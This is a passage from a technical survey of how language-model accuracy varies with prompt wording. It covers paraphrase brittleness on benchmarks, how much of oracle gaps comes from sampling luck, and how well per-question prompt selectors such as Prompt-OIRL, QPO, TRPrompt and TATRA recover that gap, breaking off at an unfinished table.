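Real profiles differ less than this. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility on a benchmark was within two points of each other. In 62 of these pairs, one model scored higher on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5, but both leads were at least two points in only 11 pairs. The largest difference among those 11 was on MMLU, where Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

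### How the wordings were made

Faghih and colleagues tested 20 models on MMLU, 18 on BFCL, and 21 each on GSM8K, MATH-500, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. The models range from the tiny Phi-1.5 to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

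GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the paraphrases. Some of its instructions asked for a change of structure, such as reordering clauses or switching between active and passive voice. Others asked for a tone, such as formal, casual or polite. Each paraphrase then had to pass three checks:

1. It could share at most 80% of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two texts.
2. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Mini had to agree that the two versions asked the same thing.
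3. A smaller model trained to recognise logical entailment had to find that each version implied the other.

Faghih and colleagues kept only questions with at least five usable wordings. The typical question had seven to ten, depending on the benchmark.

Five people then judged 1,072 pairs of wordings and agreed with the automatic checks on 97% to 98% of them. Even a few errors matter, because one odd wording is enough to make a question count as brittle. On GSM8K the disagreement was 2.3%. If 2.3% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had six paraphrases, about 13% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. But a faulty paraphrase matters only if it changes whether the model is right, and some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes, so the true effect on the share of brittle questions is probably well below 13 points.

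Faghih and colleagues also note, however, that their brittle shares are lower bounds for the full range of possible wordings, because testing more wordings can only move a question from reliable or absent to brittle. Their paraphrases do not reflect how often real users choose each wording, so one that makes a model fail counts the same whether thousands of people would write it or nobody would. All the questions are in English, and answers are scored only as right or wrong.

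### Brittle questions, and the distance to "at least one wording"

The table shows medians over models, in percent. "Original wording" is ordinary benchmark accuracy. The last column is the difference between the medians in the second and fourth columns.

| Benchmark | Original wording | Every wording | At least one wording | Brittle | Distance from original to at least one (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
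| TruthfulQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 | 55.0 | 27.3 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 37.0 | 16.6 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| BFCL | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 | 9.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 | 4.0 |
| SimpleQA | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

SimpleQA has the smallest brittle share only because these models can answer very few of its questions. Of the SimpleQA questions that a typical model solves at all, roughly nine in ten are brittle, compared with about one in five on GSM8K. Some models are much worse than the median, and the highest brittle share on GSM8K was 71%.

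The distance in the last column is like an oracle gap, but measured from the benchmark's own wording instead of from the best prompt in a pool. That wording is only a little better than average. In the models that Faghih and colleagues compared by size, accuracy with it was about two points above average accessibility on GSM8K and within two points of it on TruthfulQA, MMLU and BFCL.

The distance also includes lucky guesses, as the hindsight oracle does. A model that made a new random guess among four options for each of seven wordings would be right at least once 87% of the time. Real models tend to repeat the same guess, so the effect on MMLU is smaller, but lucky guesses could still account for a good part of the 17 points.

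A stricter test is whether a model answers a question correctly under most wordings. Of the TruthfulQA questions that the median model failed in the original wording, it solved 56% under at least one other wording but only 13% under a majority of wordings. So only about 7 of the 27 points come from questions that the model failed in the original wording but solved under most wordings. On GSM8K, the shares were 64% and 28%.

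Voting would gain those 7 points but lose the questions that the model solves in the original wording and fails in most others. *Same Question, Different Answers*, by the same group, took a majority vote over the paraphrases for 13 models on four benchmarks. Compared with the original wording, voting changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +3.8 points, and it lowered accuracy more often than it raised it.

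That study also tried having the model rephrase each SimpleQA question several times before answering. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, by 0.6 to 3.1 points, but all six also declined fewer questions, so for most of them the gain may come from trying more questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, went from 9.2% correct to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. The seventh model, GPT-4o, declined more questions and gave fewer correct answers. GPT-4.1 is the best evidence for a real effect, since it gained 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers.

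### Five wordings against five attempts at one wording

As with the variance split in Brittlebench, one answer per wording can't show how much of the variation is due to chance. Faghih and colleagues therefore sampled answers from GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7, and compared answers to different wordings with repeated answers to the same wording. Answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers did in 11 of 12 settings.

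They then gave each method five attempts per question. Compared with five attempts at a single wording, spreading the attempts over five wordings raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five succeeded by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

If the single wording is a typical one, it follows from arithmetic that trying several wordings raises the chance of at least one success and lowers the chance of succeeding every time. Suppose half of a question's wordings have a 90% success rate and the other half 10%. Five tries with one wording will produce at least one success 99.999% of the time if the wording is good and 41% if it is bad, or 70% on average. With a new wording drawn for each try, the figure is 97%. The chance of five successes out of five is 30% with one wording and 3% with a new wording each time. The experiment measures the size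 of the effect, and at the low end of the range, rephrasing is barely better than asking again with the same wording.

Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) that the gain from varying a prompt depends on what is varied. They had GPT-4o mini write 100 programs for each problem in MBPP, a set of short coding tasks. With an unchanged prompt, at least one program was correct for 82.1% of the problems. Varying the suggested problem-solving strategy raised this to 89.9%, while varying only the role assigned to the model gave 82.6% and adding lines of nonsense poetry gave 81.6%. In a separate test, prompts that added ideas for solving the problem did best. Rephrasing the problem helped less, and repeating it word for word or adding ideas on unrelated subjects brought no gain. They also showed that the benefit can disappear when a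 majority vote picks the answer, because the right answer must then be the most common one.

The main accessibility results do not use random sampling, but some chance variation remains. When Faghih and colleagues reran four models on all 902 GSM8K questions with identical settings, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the individual results changed. Because each question has about seven wordings, these changes altered the estimated accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions. Those figures are not directly comparable with the 20% brittle share, since many of the affected questions were brittle in both runs, but they do show that a brittle share from a single run per wording overstates the effect of wording. The full check covered only GSM8K. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) similarly lists the share of problems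 solved under all five or none of five paraphrases next to each model's run-to-run disagreement.

Measuring accessibility doesn't have to take more answers than an ordinary test, since testing a random half of the questions with two wordings each takes as many answers as testing all of them with one. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this was enough to estimate average accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within five points for every model, at least 95% of the time. Testing a third of the questions with three wordings each often missed that target.

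### What prompt optimisation did to individual questions

Faghih and colleagues also used accessibility to see what changes when someone improves the instruction. They ran GEPA and MIPROv2 on five models and two benchmarks, 20 optimisations in total, and tested every wording of each question before and after. The table also includes a simpler change, asking 21 models to reason step by step on TruthfulQA. All figures are averages over the runs, in percent.

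| | Step by step, TruthfulQA | Optimised, TruthfulQA | Optimised, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy, original wording | 44.4 → 45.1 | 49.0 → 56.7 | 92.2 → 89.6 |
| Solved under every wording | 27.0 → 27.9 | 19.2 → 28.3 | 60.0 → 57.0 |
| Solved under at least one wording | 60.1 → 60.2 | 74.7 → 79.2 | 97.2 → 97.0 |
| Questions with higher accessibility | 21 | 40 | 11 |
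| Questions with lower accessibility | 20 | 18 | 18 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning gained only 0.7 points overall, but it changed the accessibility of about two questions in five, split almost evenly between increases and decreases. The optimised prompts for TruthfulQA gained 7.7 points but made 18% of the questions less accessible.

On TruthfulQA, the better instruction helped mostly by making correct answers more consistent across wordings. The share of questions that a model solved under every wording rose by 9.1 points, twice as much as the share it solved under at least one. The gap between the share solved under the original wording and the share solved under at least one wording shrank only from 25.7 points to 22.5.

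On GSM8K, the optimised prompts lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average, and GEPA's lowered it by 3.8. The models already scored 92%, so there was little room to improve. GEPA's prompt for Gemma 3 4B did worst, making 35% of the questions less accessible. In the reruns with identical settings, 3% to 6% of the questions became more accessible and a similar share became less so. Chance could therefore account for between a quarter and just over half of the 11% of questions that improved with the optimised prompts, but at most about a third of the 18% that got worse.

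## How much of the oracle gap is sampling noise

Most of the oracle gaps reported so far were measured with one answer per prompt on each question, so part of each gap may be luck that a selector, which gets only one attempt per question, can't recover.

### Splitting the gap into a real gain and luck

Let $\pi_{qp}$ again be the probability that the model solves question $q$ with prompt $p$. Three expected accuracies matter here: the accuracy of the best single prompt, the one-prompt ceiling, and the accuracy of the hindsight oracle.

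$$A_{\text{single}} = \max_p \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \pi_{qp}, \qquad A_{\text{ceiling}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \max_p \pi_{qp}, \qquad A_{\text{oracle}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \Big[1-\prod_p (1-\pi_{qp})\Big]$$

The product in the last formula is the chance that every prompt fails on question $q$, provided the answers are independent. The oracle gap splits exactly into two parts:

$$A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{single}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{single}})}_{\text{real gain}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{ceiling}})}_{\text{luck}}$$

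The real gain is the most that a perfect selector could add.

Suppose five prompts each solve every question 70% of the time. Choosing between them cannot raise accuracy above 70%. But all five fail together on only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of questions, so the oracle scores 99.8%. Now suppose one prompt succeeds 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% on the rest, and a second prompt does the reverse. Either prompt alone scores 70%, always picking the better prompt for each question would score 90%, and the oracle scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%.

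| | Best single prompt | One-prompt ceiling | Hindsight oracle | Real gain (points) | Luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal prompts | 70% | 70% | 99.8% | 0 | 29.8 |
| Two prompts that suit different questions | 70% | 90% | 95% | 20 | 5 |

The first pool has the larger oracle gap and nothing to gain from a selector.

On each question, luck equals the chance that the best prompt fails multiplied by the chance that at least one other prompt succeeds. It is zero when the best prompt always succeeds, and largest when the model solves the question about half the time under several prompts.

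If someone can check each answer and retry, this luck is useful, but the prompts may not need to differ. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the oracle's accuracy over $k$ answers from a single source as the average of $1-(1-\pi_q)^k$, which is the formula above with identical prompts. In the first example, asking five times with one prompt would also reach 99.8%.

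### Why one answer per cell can't separate the two

With one answer for each pair of prompt and question, every estimated probability of a correct answer is 0 or 1. The highest estimate for a question is then 1 whenever any prompt succeeded, so the estimated ceiling equals the oracle and none of the gap appears to come from luck.

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and collecting more answers reduces this bias only slowly. For the five equal prompts, the true ceiling is 70%, but the estimated ceiling would average 99.8% with one answer per cell, 86% with ten, and about 75% with 100. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) describes the same upward bias in oracles that choose between models, and proposes correcting it by extrapolating from smaller numbers of answers or by fitting a probabilistic model.

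The independence assumption also matters, because success probabilities alone don't determine the oracle's accuracy, as Chen (2026, not the Chen who reran GEPA) shows in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* If two prompts each succeed half the time, the oracle scores 50% when they always succeed together, 75% when they are independent and 100% when one succeeds exactly when the other fails. The ceiling is 50% in all three cases.

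### Models, trained versions and vote counts

Three studies from 2026 measured how much of an oracle's advantage was luck. None of them compared prompts.

Chen compared 11 small open models on GSM8K, 500 MATH problems and GPQA Diamond, using 30 stored answers per model per question, sampled at a low temperature of 0.2. The table gives accuracies in percent and differences in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the others.

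| Benchmark | Best single model | One-model ceiling | Hindsight oracle | Real gain | Luck | Luck as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 12% |
| MATH | 82.6 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.4 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 32.3 | 5.1 | 14% |

The oracle figures assume that the models' answers are independent. When Chen paired the answers in the order they were stored, the oracle's accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Luck raised the oracle's accuracy on 13 of 500 GSM8K questions, 113 of 500 MATH questions and 73 of 198 GPQA questions, by an average of 14 to 16 points on those questions. The estimate of luck is probably somewhat low, because Chen estimated the ceiling from the same 30 answers used to pick the best model for each question. With only five answers per model and question, the estimate for MATH was 2.4 points instead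 of 3.5.

The 32-point gain on GPQA may also partly reflect luck. Eight of the 11 models scored below 30% on questions where guessing scores 25%. At a low temperature, a model that guesses tends to repeat its guess, so a lucky guess can look like reliable skill over 30 answers. If 11 models each settled on a random option and never changed it, at least one would be right on 96% of the questions. The one-model ceiling doesn't remove this kind of luck, because it only removes luck that changes between runs.

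Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model five times on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed, so the five versions should hardly differ in which problems they are good at. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 test problems and counted a problem as covered if a version got at least 10% of its answers right, meaning at least two of the 16. An oracle that picked the best version for each problem had coverage 11.3 percentage points higher than the best single version.

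To estimate how much of that gap chance would produce, they pooled the 80 results for each problem and randomly reassigned them to five groups of 16. This removes any real difference between the versions but preserves each problem's difficulty. Across 2,000 shuffles, the gap averaged 9.6 points, and 7.4% of the shuffles had a gap at least as large as the real one. In a second test, which also preserved each version's total number of right answers so that a generally better version stayed better, the figure was 6.3%. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level.

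They then chose the best version for each problem from eight answers and scored it on the other eight. The gap was 2.0 points, compared with 14.8 when they used the same eight answers for both choosing and scoring. In a rerun with 64 new answers per version, the gap also fell, to 5.8 points, with a chance level of 4.7.

The test could still miss a modest real gain. In simulations where the versions differed slightly on every problem and the real gap was about 5 points, the test detected the gap half the time with 16 answers per cell and 90% of the time with 64. The test did detect specialists when the researchers trained two versions for longer on different datasets. The gap was then 5.4 points, against a chance level of about 3, and none of the 2,000 re-deals produced a gap that large.

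In the third study, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), the columns are numbers of votes. The study collected 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question from two small models. For each question, the oracle chose either a single answer or a majority vote over 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 answers. It scored 48.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B, 14 points above a single answer, and 44.0% with Llama 3 8B, 17 points above.

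Bahuguna then chose the number of votes on a random half of the answers and scored it on the other half. This lowered the oracle by 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama, but it left out the 64-vote option, which leaves no answers to test on. In a further check, Bahuguna used pools of 32 answers, included a vote over the whole pool, and estimated the overstatement at 4.3 points for Qwen and 4.9 for Llama. Bahuguna's revised estimate of the gain is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

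Some of the remaining gain comes from voting, which needs no selector. Always using 64 votes scored 36.9% with Qwen and 31.3% with Llama, so the oracle beat the best fixed choice by about 12 and 13 points before any correction. The rest of the gain depends on knowing whether the model's most common answer to a question is right, because voting hurts when it is wrong. Whether that answer is right is stable across the two halves of the answers, so this part of the gain remains after the split, but knowing it is nearly the same as knowing the correct answer.

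### Other checks, with larger and smaller shares of luck

The share of the oracle gap that comes from sampling noise varies widely between studies. *VidRouteBench* (2026) measured the gain from choosing a video generator and settings separately for each request. Choosing on one random seed and scoring on another kept 47% of that gain. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), an oracle that picks the best of nine language models for each question scored 82.7% with one answer per model. The score stayed close to that when researchers collected ten answers per model to 5,000 questions and marked each model right or wrong by majority. This supports a large real gap, but majority marking counts a model that succeeds six times in ten as always succeeding, so a single attempt with the best model would be less accurate than the oracle's score suggests.

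Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, changed which layers of a model ran, and in what order, without changing its weights. Their oracle chose between the normal order and ten alternatives. They sampled every answer twice and counted an alternative only if it was right both times. This lowered the oracle's score by 16 to 26 points for models still in pre-training. The drop was smaller, 4 to 10 points, for models later trained to follow instructions, because they answer more consistently.

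The stricter oracle can exceed the true ceiling, so it is not the conservative floor they call it. If five alternatives each succeed 70% of the time on every question, each succeeds twice in a row 49% of the time. At least one would then pass on 1 − 0.51⁵ = 96.5% of questions, when the true ceiling is 70%. Requiring two successes removes some of the luck, but much of it can remain when the pool is large.

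### What carries over to prompts

The formulas use only the success probabilities in a table, so they hold whether the columns are models, trained versions or prompts. The gap sizes measured for models do not carry over to prompts, because models differ in what they have learned, while paraphrased instructions all go to the same model. A pool of prompts will usually have a smaller real gain than a pool of models, and sampling noise will make up a larger share of its gap. The five trained versions that differ only in random seed are probably a closer comparison for a set of paraphrased instructions than Chen's 11 models.

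A real gain does exist for some prompts, as the repeated answers to "Please" and "I order you" in the Wharton tests showed.

Temperature also affects how much of the gap is luck. Many prompt experiments turn off random sampling, so the luck defined above is small and the measured ceiling is close to the oracle. But turning off sampling doesn't make the successes predictable. If a trivial rewording changes an uncertain model's answer, the result is repeatable but still arbitrary, much like BERT's guesses.

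### An oracle over three prompts with no reason to specialise

Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, computed a prompt oracle of this kind, with sampling turned off and one answer per question. They used LaMP-2, a test in which the model predicts which of 15 categories a particular user would give a news article. The prompt tells the model how to turn the user's past choices into a short profile, which the model then uses to classify the article. They tested 200 users, with one article each.

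The hand-written prompt got 155 users right (77.5%), and a version rewritten by GEPA got 153 (76.5%). The third prompt, a control, got 148 (74.0%). GEPA had rewritten it with each user's profile drawn from a different user's history, so GEPA couldn't learn how to fit a profile to its owner. The test used the users' real histories for all three prompts. Choosing the best of the three prompts for each user got 172 right (86.0%), an oracle gap of 8.5 points. On LaMP-3, where the model predicts a user's rating of a product from 1 to 5, the oracle cut the average error from 0.400 with the best single prompt to 0.245.

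Byrne and colleagues argue that this headroom comes from differences in phrasing, not from prompts that suit different users. The oracle gets credit whenever the control prompt happens to produce a right answer, even though the control's training contained no useful signal about users.

The control accounts for only a small part of the gap, though. The hand-written prompt was right on 15 users that the rewritten one got wrong, and the reverse was true for 13. Between them, the two prompts were right on 168 users, and the control adds four.

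A better reason for doubt is that three interchangeable prompts could produce the same results. All three prompts were right for 132 of the 200 users and wrong for 28. Suppose the model would be right for 125 users and wrong for 22 whatever the prompt, and that each prompt has an even chance of success on each of the other 53. Each prompt would then average about 152 right answers, and the oracle would average 171. The real prompts averaged 152 and their oracle got 172, so these results are no evidence that any prompt suited particular users.

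Byrne and colleagues state that no selector could recover the headroom from a user's own history, but they didn't build one to check. They also ran each prompt only once, on one article per user. A second article from each user would have shown whether the prompt that scored best on the first tends to score best again.

### Estimating the real gain

A sound estimate needs several answers to each question under each prompt, with separate answers used to choose a prompt and to score it. The steps below combine the checks that Bahuguna and Cakiroglu and colleagues used.

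1. Fix the prompts, the scoring rule and the model's settings, then collect the same number of answers for every question under every prompt. Ten prompts, 200 questions and 20 answers per cell come to 40,000 answers.
2. Split the answers in each cell at random into two halves. Use the first half to pick the best prompt for each question and also the best single prompt overall.
3. Score both choices on the second half and take the difference. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.
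4. Run the re-deal test. Shuffle the results for each question among the prompts, recompute the gap, and repeat about 2,000 times. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value. If some prompts are better overall, use the version that also keeps each prompt's total.
5. Add a known amount of specialisation to the data and check how often the test detects it. If it often misses a gain large enough to matter, collect more answers.

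The split in steps 2 and 3 would give the right answer for the five equal prompts, because whichever prompt does best on the first half will score about 70% on the second. When prompts do suit different questions, the split tends to underestimate the ceiling, because noise sometimes leads to the wrong choice of prompt. In the example with two prompts and a 90% ceiling, choosing based on one answer per prompt would score 78% on new answers, and choosing based on ten would score 89%. The estimate without a split is too high on average, so reporting both gives a range that should usually contain the true ceiling.

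The best single prompt must also be chosen using the first half. When Cakiroglu and colleagues chose it using the scoring half, their gap fell from 2.0 points to −0.7, because that prompt then benefited from luck in the same answers used to score it. The ordinary oracle gap has a milder form of this bias, since the top score in a pool of prompts is partly luck, as with the 36 equal prompts.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves that this makes the measured gap too small on average, and gives confidence intervals that allow for it. For eight models on 300 MMLU questions, the gap was 30.7 points. An ordinary 95% interval was 25.5 to 36.2 points, while the paper's was 18.1 to 42.6. The paper's intervals cover uncertainty about which questions were in the test, but they can't separate luck from real gain, because each model answered each question once.

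Splitting the answers doesn't help when sampling is off, because the two halves are nearly identical and a lucky guess in one half recurs in the other. The gap then has to be tested with a selector that picks a prompt from the question's text alone, on questions it has not seen.

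## Choosing a prompt for each question: what selectors recover

Researchers have built selectors since 2023. Some score a fixed pool of prompts and pick one, some train a model to write a new prompt for each question, and some build several prompts when the question arrives and combine the answers. Most gain less than five percentage points over a good task-level prompt, and several do worse than it on some tests. The 2023 and 2024 studies used models that have since been replaced, but they are still the most direct tests of choosing between wordings.

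### Scoring a fixed pool

Prompt-OIRL, the method that Sun and colleagues built, uses the question-by-prompt table as training data. It works in four steps:

1. Run every prompt in the pool on thousands of training questions and record which answers are right.
2. Convert each question and each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text.
3. Train a program on the two embeddings to predict whether the model will answer correctly.
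4. For a new question, predict the success of every prompt and send the model only the one with the highest prediction.

If $\hat\pi_{qp}$ is the predicted chance that prompt $p$ solves question $q$, the selector picks

$$\hat p(q) = \arg\max_{p} \hat\pi_{qp}$$

The name stands for offline inverse reinforcement learning, but the core is an ordinary classifier made of many small decision trees.

Sun and colleagues used six known prompts, from "The answer is:" to an instruction to imagine three experts solving the problem together. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and TigerBot 13B on three sets of arithmetic problems. Averaged over the nine pairs of model and problem set, the prompt that did best in training scored 59.4% on held-out questions, and the selector, which chose a prompt for each question, scored 63.9%. A hindsight oracle that always picks the best of the six prompts for each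 question averages 85.1%, so the selector closed 4.5 points of a 25.7-point gap, or about 17%.

The paper's headline gains of 8.8% and 24.3% are relative, not percentage points. The 24.3% gain comes from a setting where the baseline had only one prompt, picked without regard to quality, while the selector could also choose from extra prompts. The selector reached 59.0% in that setting, slightly less than the best of the six prompts used alone.

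About a third of the 4.5-point average comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo on one set of short word problems, where accuracy rose from 71.8% to 85.5%. Reusing a prompt that had worked on the most similar training question did almost as well, at 85.3%. Near-copies of the test questions in the training data would explain both results. The paper's version of SVAMP, one of the three sets, has 19,690 problems, compared with 1,000 in the original. When Sun and colleagues trained the selector on GSM8K instead and applied it to the same word problems, accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

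On GSM8K itself, the predictions contained almost no information. With Llama 2 7B, no prompt in the pool solved more than 24.8% of the questions, so always predicting failure would be right at least 75% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the trained predictor.

### Reading the model's internal signals

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, looked for a sign inside the model that a prompt was working. They measured saliency, which multiplies each attention weight by how strongly the model's output depends on it. They found that correct answers tended to come with a stronger flow of information from the question to the prompt, and from both of these to the written reasoning. The score for a prompt is a weighted sum of the three flows:

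$$S = \lambda_1 I_{\text{question}\to\text{prompt}} + \lambda_2 I_{\text{question}\to\text{reasoning}} + \lambda_3 I_{\text{prompt}\to\text{reasoning}}$$

The score depends on the model's reasoning, so the method can grade a prompt only after the model has answered with it. Yuan and colleagues therefore tried two procedures with a pool of nine prompts. One works through the prompts in order and stops when a score passes a threshold. The other runs all nine, keeps the three with the highest scores, and takes their majority answer.

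Yuan and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 14B on six benchmarks. The voting version beat the best of the nine prompts on each benchmark by 1.3 to 3.4 points, averaging 2.3. On GSM8K, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 64.5% to 66.3%. The sequential version gained 0.1 points on average and lost accuracy in five of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. With Llama 3 70B, the voting version gained 1.2 points on average. They did not report an oracle.

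Most of the gain seems to come from voting. When Yuan and colleagues used only the highest-scoring prompt for each question, Llama 3 8B did worse than with the best single prompt on all three benchmarks they list, for example 53.0% against 56.7% on MMLU. The scores are still useful for discarding bad prompts, because a vote over all nine prompts did much worse than a vote over the top three. They did not test a vote over three sampled answers from the best single prompt, which would show how much the choice of prompts adds.

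One of the benchmarks, Causal Judgement, asks yes-or-no questions, and Llama 3 8B scored below 20% on it with every method. The scoring program probably failed to read most of the replies, so the gains there are weak evidence of better reasoning.

### Training a model to write the prompt

A selector can't do better than the best prompt in its pool. Kong, Mao and colleagues (2024) removed this limit in *QPO* by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write a prompt for each question. They started with 150 prompts, 30 from earlier work and 120 rewritten by ChatGPT, and tested groups of them on about 350 questions. The reward for each result combined whether the answer was right, how confident the model was in it, and the prompt's average accuracy on the task.

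GPT-2 then learned to produce each prompt from the question and the reward the prompt had earned. To get a prompt for a new question, they gave the model the question and the maximum reward. In each of three extra rounds, they used the trained model to write prompts for more training questions, tested those prompts, added the results to the data and trained again.

On six language-understanding tasks with Llama 2 7B, QPO averaged 70.9% accuracy, 6.7 points above the best task-level method (64.2%). No task-level method was best on every task, and QPO's gain shrinks to 4.5 points when it is compared with the best one for each task (66.4% on average). With six worked examples in the prompt, the gain falls to 2.7 points. On GSM8K and SVAMP with GPT-3.5 Turbo, QPO averaged 88.6%, compared with 84.5% for a prompt asking the model to reason step by step.

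Kong and colleagues report that the written prompts had fairly low accuracy when each was used on all the test questions, which suggests that the match between prompt and question matters. They did not report the accuracy of the best of the 150 starting prompts or of an oracle.

*TRPrompt* (Nica, Zakazov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the numerical reward with written comments. One copy of Llama 3 8B writes a prompt for a question, a second answers the question using that prompt, and a third compares the answer with the correct one and comments on the prompt. The first copy then learns to reproduce each prompt from the question and the comment. After each round, the optimiser TextGrad searches for the comment that leads to the best new prompts, and the first copy receives that comment with every new question.

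The table compares accuracy on held-out questions with the accuracy of the prompt "Let's think step by step". GSMHard is a version of GSM8K with harder numbers. The last column gives the difference in accuracy as a number of questions.

| Test | Step by step (%) | TRPrompt (%) | Difference (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMHard | 28.0 | 31.8 | +12 of 319 |
| MATH | 39.4 | 41.4 | +68 of 3,369 |
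| GSM8K | 85.6 | 84.5 | −14 of 1,319 |

The baseline is one well-known phrase rather than a prompt optimised for each test, so the gain over a good task-level prompt is probably smaller. When Nica and colleagues trained the prompt writer on one dataset and tested it on another, its scores ranged from 2.5 points below the phrase's to 0.1 points above.

Some of the gain may also come from extra work on the problem, because a model that reads the question before writing a prompt can put part of the solution into the prompt. Nica and colleagues show an early prompt that included calculations, though by the last round the prompts contained more general advice.

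Both groups retested Prompt-OIRL. On GSM8K, it scored 87.5% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 84.5% with Llama 3 8B, while step-by-step prompts scored 88.0% and 85.6%. On MATH, it scored 21.3%, while "Let's think step by step" scored 39.4%. If Nica and colleagues used the original six prompts, the selector could have chosen that phrase for every question and scored 18 points higher.

### Building and combining prompts at answer time

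TATRA, from Dziuba, Kuchta and colleagues (2026), in *TATRA*, needs no training questions. For each test question, it does the following:

1. A model writes 16 worked examples, spread evenly over the possible answers.
2. The model paraphrases the question ten times.
3. It answers the original and each paraphrase, with the examples in the prompt.
4. The process repeats 15 times with new examples and paraphrases, and the majority of the 165 answers wins.

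The paraphrases are the only part of the prompt that clearly depends on the question. Dziuba and colleagues describe the examples as specific to each question too, but the inputs they list for the example writer don't include the question, and their pseudocode creates the examples before it reaches any test question.

Every method ran on Qwen 2.5 7B. The table compares TATRA with the best task-level optimiser on each test, in percent. DeepMath contains hard maths problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

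| Test | Best task-level prompt | TATRA | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven text-classification tasks | 82.8 | 84.2 | +1.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.1 | 95.0 | +2.8 |
| DeepMath | 25.3 | 27.8 | +2.5 |
| MATH-500 | 48.7 | 43.2 | −5.5 |
| MedQA | 53.3 | 45.6 | −7.7 |

Most of the classification gain comes from TREC, the question-sorting task. Without it, TATRA leads by 0.3 points.

MedQA accuracy fell to 28.1% when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the examples and paraphrases while Qwen still answered the questions. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so Llama's rewrites may have lost medical details. On GSM8K, the same change made almost no difference.

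The optimised prompts may score lower than TATRA partly because TATRA takes a majority vote over 165 answers per question. The comparison tables don't include the same vote over 165 answers to one fixed prompt, so they can't separate the effect of varying the prompt from the effect of voting. They also don't include an oracle.

### Choosing a method instead of a wording

*Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the newest selector study that includes a frontier model of 2025, varies far more than wording. It compares six ways of using the same model: answering directly, reasoning step by step, alternating reasoning with tool use (called ReAct), planning before acting, criticising and revising a first answer, and writing code to solve the problem. The last four can search the web and run programs.

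One study tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B on 761 questions from ten benchmarks. On the programming test HumanEval, asking GPT-5 to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 85% to 70%. On GAIA, where many questions need a web search, GPT-5 solved 28% of questions when asked directly and 72% with ReAct, which let it use a search engine. Part of any oracle gap here therefore comes from giving the model a search engine when it needs one.

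Zhou and colleagues trained a router that reads a question's embedding and chooses a method. Averaged over the four models, direct answering scored 47.6%, the best fixed method 50.3% and the router 53.1%. The oracle, which left out direct answering, averaged 69.4%. If these averages cover the same questions, the share of the gap that the router recovered depends on the starting point:

$$\frac{53.1-47.6}{69.4-47.6} = 25\% \qquad\qquad \frac{53.1-50.3}{69.4-50.3} = 15\%$$

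The second figure matches the oracle gap as defined in this field's usual table. In the first, the router's gain also includes the gain from using the best fixed method everywhere. Zhou and colleagues report that the router recovered 37% of the gap in the best case.

They also asked each model to choose its own method. GPT-5 reached 67.1%, but the other three models did worse than when answering directly. The paper ranks all four below the trained router, but an accuracy of 67.1% would recover 43% of GPT-5's oracle gap, more than the router's maximum of 37%. The two figures probably come from different sets of questions.

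### How much of the gap is task type

Another option is to use the best of the five methods for each benchmark, instead of choosing separately for each question. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the third column is calculated from the benchmark scores.

| Model | Best single method | Best method per benchmark | Oracle | Share of gap closed by benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
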